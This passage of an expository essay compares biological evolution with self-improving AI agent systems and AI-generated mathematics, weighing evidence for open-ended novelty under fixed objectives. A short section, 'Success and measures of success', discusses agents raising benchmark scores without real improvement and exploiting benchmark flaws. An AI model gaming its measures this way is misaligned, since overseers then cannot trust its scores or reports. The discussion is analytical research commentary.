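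The researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks besides coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior so that the robot can learn. The table gives each version's median scores on test tasks across five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
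| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Initial agent makes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zero scores on paper review make the improvement look larger than it was. The initial agent scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, while random guessing would have been right about half the time. The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, similar to the earlier system's gain.

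The best evidence that the agents got better at improving themselves comes from a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze the part that rewrites code and gave it 50 rounds to build a grader. The best graders agreed with human experts 63 per cent of the time, while the initial agent's typical result was zero. Transferring only the rewriting part worked almost as well (62 per cent), but transferring only the task-solving part achieved 10 per cent. The evolved agents had started keeping records of past scores and notes on what had worked, which are useful for almost any task. This advantage may not last, because when the rewriting part could keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 64 per cent and new ones reached 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

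The agents could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. They also could not change how parents were chosen, except in a side experiment that began with random choice and let them rewrite the rule. In every run, they wrote versions of a textbook formula that balances picking options that have done well against picking those that have had few trials. Average test scores were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The agents in this experiment partly controlled which of them had offspring, but the rules they wrote still ranked candidates by benchmark score.

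*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems like this "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their results do not yet establish unbounded improvement. Scores levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they suggest may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring. However, novelty can continue after scores level off.

The robot task gives a small example of a new behavior. During evolution, the agents wrote rewards only for walking forward. In the final test, they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, and their rewards nearly always taught it to jump rather than just stand tall. Jumping was new to these agents' robots, but the researchers already knew it was the better solution when they chose the test.

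### Agents that share what they learn

A discovery in the Darwin Gödel Machine normally benefits only the descendants of the agent that made it. The same limit applies to the bacteria in Lenski's flasks, because they do not exchange genes. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents share discoveries across lineages. In each round, the system chooses two parent agents and shows both of them the pair's past code changes and logs of failed tasks. Each parent then uses what the other has learned to produce a child.

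To choose the parents, the system lists which tasks each agent has solved and calculates how different the lists are. The distance between two agents is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, a standard measure of overlap. If each has solved five tasks and four of these are the same, the distance is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it, and its overall score is:

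score = share of tasks solved × √novelty

Each agent's score is the share of tasks it solves multiplied by the square root of its novelty, and the two agents with the highest scores become parents. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. It ranks above an agent that solves 60 per cent but has a novelty of 0.09, which scores 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.

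This measure is closer to novelty search than counting children is, because it compares what agents can do. However, it only detects differences in which of the given tasks they solve, so an agent that solved the same tasks as its neighbors by a completely new method would have a novelty of zero. Measured novelty also shrinks as agents approach a perfect score, because they increasingly solve the same tasks.

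On SWE-bench the best agent reached 71.0 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot the figures were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent. Evolution does not account for the whole rise from the starting scores of 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 38.2 per cent on Polyglot, because Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger language model partway through the runs. They switched at the equivalent point in both systems, so comparing the two systems is fairer than comparing final scores with starting scores.

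Weng and colleagues also traced nine important changes to the agents' tools. The best agent in the sharing system had combined eight of them, compared with five for the best agent in the other system. Like the activity statistics of Bedau and colleagues, this record shows innovations spreading, which a success rate cannot show. But nine changes chosen for their importance are too few to show whether new kinds of tool would keep appearing.

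Yan and colleagues reran this system alongside their own, which learns from the records of all agents instead of only two parents. With the same models and schedule, their system scored higher on both SWE-bench (72.1 per cent against 68.9) and Polyglot (96.7 against 90.8). It left only about seven of Polyglot's 225 tasks unsolved, so scores on that benchmark can rise little further, whatever else the agents might become able to do.

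They also measured how many tasks a population can solve that its best agent cannot. In one run of the sharing system, the agents together solved nine more of 60 tasks than the best agent did alone. Their own system reduced this gap by 30 per cent on SWE-bench and almost eliminated it on Polyglot. This helps anyone who wants one strong agent, but it may not increase variety, because when the best agent can solve everything that any agent can, the benchmark gives no reason to keep the others.

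### A benchmark that gets harder

If fixed tasks cause the plateau, changing the tasks might prevent it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, tried this with agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. The agents can rewrite their own methods and tools but not the checker. They work on 76 problems from a pool of 365, which has three levels: simple exercises, competition problems and problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for university students. After each generation, the system updates the problems:

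1. If the best agent solved 30 per cent or less, leave the problems as they are.
2. Otherwise, remove up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved.
3. Replace each one with a problem from the next level if the best agent solves at least 70 per cent of the current level. If not, use another problem from the same level.
4. Test the best agent again to find out how much harder the new set is.

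If the best agent's score drops from 40 to 32 per cent on the new problems, later scores are multiplied by 1.25. This multiplier had reached 3.17 by the end of the run.

Li and colleagues compared 15 generations of agents on the benchmark that got harder with 15 on a fixed one. They then tested selected agents on 244 competition problems that neither run had used. The original agent solved 12.7 per cent of them. The best agent from the run with the harder benchmark solved 45.1 per cent, while the top two agents from the fixed run solved 32.0 and 26.6 per cent.

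These runs are weak evidence that the hardening caused this difference. There was only one run of each kind, so one lucky mutation could have decided the outcome. The researchers also tested nine agents from the hardening run and only two from the fixed run, which gave the hardening run more chances to produce a high score. The strongest reason for doubt is that the hardening run already had an agent that solved 38.9 per cent in generation 2, when the multiplier was only 1.11. That agent beat both agents tested from the fixed run before the problems had become much harder. Later agents were not reliably better, and one from generation 9 solved 11.9 per cent, fewer than the original agent.

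The paper does not measure novelty, but it describes how the agents' methods changed. The most successful agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and repaired the mistakes. Several lineages tried to break a theorem into smaller statements, prove these separately and assemble the results. The strongest hand-designed systems work similarly, and one solves 99.2 per cent of the same test problems, though with a different language model. In the evolving population, other methods outcompeted this approach because the final assembly usually failed and a nearly complete proof received the same score as no proof.

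Lehman and Stanley warned about this kind of deception. It also resembles the situation of the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU. Making the problems harder did not solve it, because partial success on harder problems earned no credit either. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding verified parts of a proof might help.

Like reproduction, the hardening benchmark has a fixed form and changing content. Lean must always accept an agent's proofs, but which proofs the agent needs depends on what earlier agents have mastered. The outer measure consists of the checker, the pool of problems and the rule for replacing them. Agents do not write problems, so the benchmark could not get harder once they had mastered the whole pool. Another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, goes further and lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. It is meant for tasks that, unlike proofs, have no fixed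 standard of correctness.

### Evolving the objectives themselves

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolve reward functions instead of agents' code. Each member of the population pairs a reward function with a policy, the behavior a simulated agent learns by trying to maximize that reward. The system runs in a card-handling world and three simulations of moving bodies, including a running robot named Cheetah.

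In every generation, the system scores every policy under every reward. A policy and its reward survive as a pair if the policy does better on that reward than every other policy and better than random actions. No single scale therefore ranks all the pairs, much as reproductive success does not rank elephants against bacteria. A language model called the Planner then chooses parents and describes what sort of reward to try next, and another model writes the code.

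The robot policies included a backward gallop, a low crawl and repeated jumping on the spot. In the card world, early rewards required cards in ascending order, and later ones added equal spacing, prime numbers and divisibility. In one run, a versatile policy outscored several specialists on their own rewards, which eliminated them. New rewards in later generations restored the variety.

Bolouri and colleagues measure diversity by scoring each policy under all the rewards in the population, then calculating the average distance between the policies' sets of scores. Across the four simulated worlds, with three runs in each, final diversity averaged 0.38. It was 0.22 in a version without the Planner and 0.16 in a version that wrote each new reward without reference to existing ones.

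However, diversity measures how much the current policies differ from one another, not whether they are new, so a population that cycled through the same ten behaviors forever could score as high as one that kept producing new ones. The rewards used for comparison also differ between methods and change from one generation to the next, so the numbers are not on the same scale.

A second test avoids the problem of scale. Before evolution began, the researchers set ten new tasks in the card world. For each method, they later trained a controller to choose among 15 saved policies. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller using Habitats policies beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62 per cent of comparisons. The controllers for the other two methods did so in 53 and 47 per cent. The evolved behaviors were therefore useful as well as different, at least for tasks in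 the same world.

Some of the variety came from the design, because the Planner receives the diversity score and can choose new rewards to raise it. Diversity is therefore partly an objective here, as it was in the archive of Genesis. The language model that writes the rewards is also an important source of new forms, and it does not evolve. In the card world, final diversity was about 0.80 with the strongest model and 0.38 and 0.49 with two others.

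The objectives change, but the survival rule, the simulated worlds and the training procedure stay fixed, and together they favor rewards that a policy can learn within a set amount of practice. A reward for a remarkable skill that is slow to learn would probably die out, because the policy trained on it would not have time to beat random actions or its rivals. Quick learnability is therefore something like a hidden objective. The main runs lasted 6 to 15 generations, and Bolouri and colleagues say that their limited worlds and run lengths rule out any claim of unbounded evolution.

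Habitats also counts the distinct behaviors in each generation but does not check whether they appeared in earlier ones. A direct test of novelty would describe every behavior on a common scale and count how many in each generation had never appeared before. If that count stayed above zero over thousands of generations, and the new behaviors were not just slight variations, that would be much better evidence of open-ended evolution than a rising benchmark score.

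## How far the biological case carries over to engineered AI

Engineers might take two lessons from evolution. One is that a blind process can create minds and other complex things. The other is that a search with a fixed criterion can keep producing novelty. Evidence for the first isn't always evidence for the second, and people who cite evolution in support of a plan for AI often have only one in mind.

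### Arguments that the lesson carries over

The computer scientist Jeff Clune relies on the first lesson in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn to produce general AI without engineers having to assemble it from hand-designed parts. Such an algorithm would learn the structure of neural networks, the way they learn, and the environments they learn in. Clune argues that this is the only approach certain to work, because Darwinian evolution has already produced the human mind this way.

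The argument shows that such a process can succeed under nature's conditions, but not that engineers can get the same result with the computers they will have, since Clune calls the computation that evolution needed "unfathomable". Clune also does not think that a fixed objective would be enough. He borrows Stanley and Lehman's example of trying to breed intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. All the bacteria fail equally, so the breeder cannot use the scores to choose among them.

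*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, is closer to the second lesson. Its hypothesis, as Bolouri and colleagues summarize it, is that maximizing a reward may be a sufficient basis for general intelligence. One of its examples is a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger. To do that in a forest, the squirrel has to recognize nuts, climb, remember where it buried its food and plan for winter. It would learn very little from the same reward in a cage with a bowl that refills itself. The variety of abilities comes from the forest rather than the simple reward, much as the environment determines which traits help an organism reproduce.

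Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't follow that one reward is enough for lasting novelty. The hypothesis is about abilities, and an agent could acquire every ability that its world rewards and then stop changing.

It also leaves open where the reward comes from. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that engineers choose the rewards for AI agents, while evolution gave animals theirs. They suggest replacing the single reward with a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age. Birds evolved flight, sight and hearing under this one test, although a designer would have treated each as a separate objective. As with the taipans, this account omits the ranking of organisms that pass the test, but it explains how one criterion can serve many purposes without a formula to weigh them against each other.

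### Open-endedness for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that the ingredients for open-ended AI now exist. Their definition of open-endedness does not mention objectives. An observer watches a system produce a series of items, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

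- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, some item T′ after T is even harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the series always helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

An error of T − t, for instance, would meet both conditions. After ten designs, the error would be 10 for the twentieth and 20 for the thirtieth. After fifteen designs, the error for the thirtieth would fall to 15. A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because once the observer knows it is static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Whether a system meets both conditions also depends on the observer, since a mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs and an alien engineer might find nothing new in them.

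Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended for human observers. The rules of Go and the reward for winning stayed fixed, yet AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. If they are right, an engineered system has already kept producing novelty under a fixed objective, at least for a while, as the argument from evolution implies is possible.

Clune draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of system. He writes that no amount of practice at Go will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or invent flying machines. AlphaGo did produce new ways to play Go, which is what Hughes's group is judging, but Clune is asking for abilities unrelated to Go. He blames the failure on the unchanging world outside the players, not on the reward for winning.

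### An argument that algorithms cannot find new uses

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, makes the best-known argument against applying the biological case to AI. It extends Kauffman's claim, made with Longo and Montévil, that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that an algorithm therefore can't handle unlisted uses, because it can only work within a description that someone has already fixed. They argue that organisms can discover new uses because they have goals of their own and act in a world that no description fully captures. If they are right, we can learn little from evolution about what algorithms can do.

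The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a search can find a use without having a list of uses. Natural selection had no list when lungs became swim bladders, and Bird and Layzell's evolutionary algorithm had none when one of its circuits began to work as a radio. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the radio depended on the physics of real transistors, which the algorithm didn't contain. That answer preserves the argument for closed simulations, but it implies that an algorithm connected to the physical world can find unlisted uses. Many AI agents could be connected this way, for example by running laboratory experiments.

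Hamidi and Deacon agree with part of the objection. They think evolutionary theory alone can't explain what makes something an agent, and they look for the answer in the physics of how living things sustain themselves. Coding agents don't have to keep themselves alive, so on this view they may lack goals of their own. But evolution produced the swim bladder without any fish aiming at it, so novelty may not require such goals.

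A better argument against applying the biological case to AI rests on specific differences between evolution and engineered systems, though not all of these differences support that argument.

### Success and measures of success

An agent can raise its benchmark score without becoming a better programmer. An organism can't cheat natural selection in this way, because being copied is all that counts. The RNA parasites in Ichihashi's droplets succeeded even though they made no working enzyme and used their hosts' enzyme instead, which a programmer running a benchmark would call cheating.

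*Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* argues that reproduction would be a bad objective. If a designer rewarded animals for reproducing, a predator might kill its offspring so that it could have another. Suppose one predator has ten young and kills them all, while another has two and raises both. A designer who counts births would score the first predator higher, 10 to 2, but only the second would leave descendants. The example is a good objection to rewarding births, which are a proxy, but natural selection has no separate reward, since the types that leave descendants are the ones that remain.

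This difference weakens the biological case mainly as a guide to useful novelty. A trick that exploits a flaw in a benchmark can be as new as a real solution, so cheating doesn't necessarily reduce novelty by itself. But if the trick earns a perfect score, no other behavior can rank higher, so the score no longer pushes the search toward new behaviors.

### Rivals and tasks that run out

No organism can finish outdoing its rivals, whereas an agent can finish a fixed benchmark. But engineers can also write relative objectives, such as "beat your previous version", which never changes but gets harder whenever the agent improves.

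Competition also needs a rich enough world, as Geb showed. Hughes and colleagues describe two systems with richer worlds. One is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. The training program picks tasks the agent is likely to learn from. New abilities still began to level off after about a month of training. Enlarging the agent and enlarging the set of tasks each extended what it could do, so the limit seems to have come more from the agent and its world than from the selection rule.

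The other system, POET, pairs each agent with a terrain, lets the terrains evolve too, and occasionally moves agents between them. Some agents crossed terrains that direct training could not teach an agent to cross, because they had learned the necessary skills on other terrains. Those other terrains were stepping stones of the kind that Stanley and Lehman emphasize. But the programmers' description of a terrain allows only certain shapes, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its agents can cross all of them.

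### Where new variants come from

Organisms change the conditions their descendants face. They also change how variation arises, because the genes for copying and repairing DNA can themselves mutate. Some of Lenski's populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Most self-rewriting agents, by contrast, get their changes from a language model that stays the same throughout the search.

A frozen language model has advantages over random mutation. Random edits usually stop a program from running, while a language model can make a sensible change on the first attempt. Hughes and colleagues add that these models have learned from human writing what people find interesting, which random mutation can't take into account.

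The disadvantage is that a model tends to make similar kinds of changes. Bolouri and colleagues warn about the common design in which one model receives the best candidates so far and both chooses and makes the changes to them. Selection and the model's tendencies then reinforce each other, and the population becomes less varied. A system may therefore stop producing novelty because the model no longer supplies new variation, even if the objective would have allowed more novelty.

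Developers can change the machinery of variation by replacing the model with a newer one, but they decide when to replace it and what to train the new one on. In nature, the organisms that carried new machinery were under selection, so machinery that produced useful variants could spread with them.

### The number of trials

If Earth had always had its present 10^30 or so cells and each had divided only once in a thousand years, four billion years would have produced about 4 × 10^36 cells. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds on each benchmark. In a single laboratory test, Blount searched 8.4 trillion cells of Lenski's ancestral strain for citrate users and found none. That test examined about 100 billion times as many candidates as there were rounds.

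Evolution's success under a fixed criterion may have depended on an enormous number of trials. If so, we should not expect small systems with fixed criteria to match it. It is also hard to blame the objective when a run of 80 rounds produces nothing very new, because the run may have had too few trials.

A count of trials also gives every trial equal weight. Most new cells are nearly exact copies of their parents, and most mutations do nothing useful. Random sampling found self-copying programs far sooner when about half of the bytes were instructions. Training a model on human writing improves the odds much more. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result in the company's October 2026 release at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. That figure excludes the work of the mathematicians whose papers the model had learned from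 and the computing used to train it.

### Novelty that people want

Biological evolution is evidence only that a fixed criterion can allow novelty, because its inventions did not have to be useful, safe or comprehensible to people. It produced smallpox as well as wheat. Engineers want only a small part of what an open-ended search might find. Hughes and colleagues warn that a search through all of mathematics or all proteins could get lost in obscure theorems and useless molecules. They describe steering such a search toward any objective, while keeping it open-ended, as an unsolved problem.

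One option is to reject dangerous candidates and leave the rest of the search alone. Biology gives some reason to think this could preserve novelty, because gravity rules out many animals and evolution still kept producing new ones. But gravity constrains every new animal automatically, whereas a safety filter has to detect dangers that nobody has seen before.

To judge what a system finds, people also need to understand it. Hughes and colleagues treat this understanding as part of open-endedness. If a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers, however inventive it remains.

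### A new proof under an unchanging checker

Mathematics avoids several of these difficulties. The proof language Lean checks every proof against the same logical rules, and a proof that passes is correct, so passing is much closer to real success than a benchmark score is. There is also no limit to the number of theorems to prove. If a fixed criterion leaves room for novelty anywhere in engineered AI, it should do so in mathematics.

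In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. It is about a kind of coloring puzzle in which each point in a network must receive one of a fixed set of colors. Every link has a rule under which the color at one end determines the only color allowed at the other.

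If a coloring can satisfy every rule, it is easy to find one by choosing a color for one point and following the links. The conjecture concerns networks in which a few rules must fail. It says that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell a network where 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one where at most 1 per cent can, and that this is also true for any pair of percentages closer to 100 and 0. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most experts believe no fast method exists. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the conjecture is true, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method on many practical optimization problems.

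The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough repetition that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already had. She still suspected that a proof might exist using a code she considered more natural.

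The proof has a Lean version, so a method that surprised an expert passed an unchanging test. In Taylor's scheme the novelty was probably expansive, because Moshkovitz could describe the new object with existing concepts such as "code" and "noise test". However, being new did not help the method pass. Lean also accepted a result from the same release about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, regard that result as extremely important but quote a view that its method had little originality. The paper presenting the result describes its contribution as making two existing techniques work together.

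Lean is therefore only a minimal criterion, which Lehman and Stanley already accept, so the checker alone is not evidence against them.

The checker may not have guided the search either. Only about 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean versions at first, and OpenAI said it would add others as it obtained them. The model evidently found many of the arguments before anyone had a version that Lean could check. In those cases the novelty arose under some other process of training and selection, whose details OpenAI has not published, and Lean confirmed it afterwards.

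### A target that the search reached

The goal challenges Lehman and Stanley's view more than the checker does. Proving the Unique Games Conjecture is a target in the strict sense, and an ambitious one. They would expect direct pursuit of such a target to fail, since the steps toward it rarely look promising. In this case the search reached the target by a route that specialists had not found.

They have two good replies. The first is that the model started from a large stock of human mathematics, much of it produced by people working on other problems. A target is much less deceptive once other people have laid most of the stepping stones. The second is that most searches in the same project failed. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9 per cent of them (372). It fully solved about 63 per cent of those 372 and settled special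 cases of another 27 per cent. The failures might reflect deception, but they might equally reflect problems that were too hard for the time allowed. OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems, which is too few to tell.

Hamidi and Deacon's view fits both the success and the failures. They hold that directed search can be quick and efficient when a searcher has an accurate model of its world, can represent possible solutions and can check them with little effort. Mathematics meets these conditions unusually well. Few other subjects do, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a fixed target would work as well in fields such as biology or engineering.

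The case also does little to answer Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman. A computer could in principle list every possible Lean proof in order of length, so no valid proof lies outside the description that programmers fixed. The list would be useless in practice, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10^147 texts of 100 characters, and proofs of major theorems are far longer. The new code shows that an algorithm can find something surprising in a space too large to search exhaustively, but not that it can find possibilities nobody could have listed.

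### The people who chose the problem

Khot stated the conjecture, other mathematicians made it famous by showing how much depended on it, and OpenAI gave it to the model. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving. It accepts 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever. A system that chose its own statements and only had to pass Lean's check could therefore produce endless correct theorems without producing any that people wanted.

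People also have to check that Lean is verifying the right statement. Johan Commelin, who directs an organization that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that human experts must read the Lean code to do this, and that some of OpenAI's formal versions appeared to prove less than the papers claimed. This still leaves a proxy, but a small one. The paper on the zeta function result is 199 pages long, and the formal statement that a person must read is nine lines.

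Lean also can't check whether a proof explains anything. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from an AI system. A correct proof that no one understands gives a mathematician who wants to know why the conjecture is true only part of what they were looking for.

AI systems could choose some of the problems that people now choose. Results in the release already build on each other. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers cite the zeta function result, and that a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two further new theorems. Each theorem can make others possible to prove, as trees made it possible for giraffes to evolve, so a system could keep finding new problems by looking at what its latest results make possible.

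It would still need a way to tell which of those problems matter. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a language model as a stand-in for a human observer, since it has learned what people find interesting. That would bring back a proxy that a search could learn to exploit. For now, experts do much of the judging. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a test that uses Lean to check answers to open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose the test's 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty, which Lean cannot measure.
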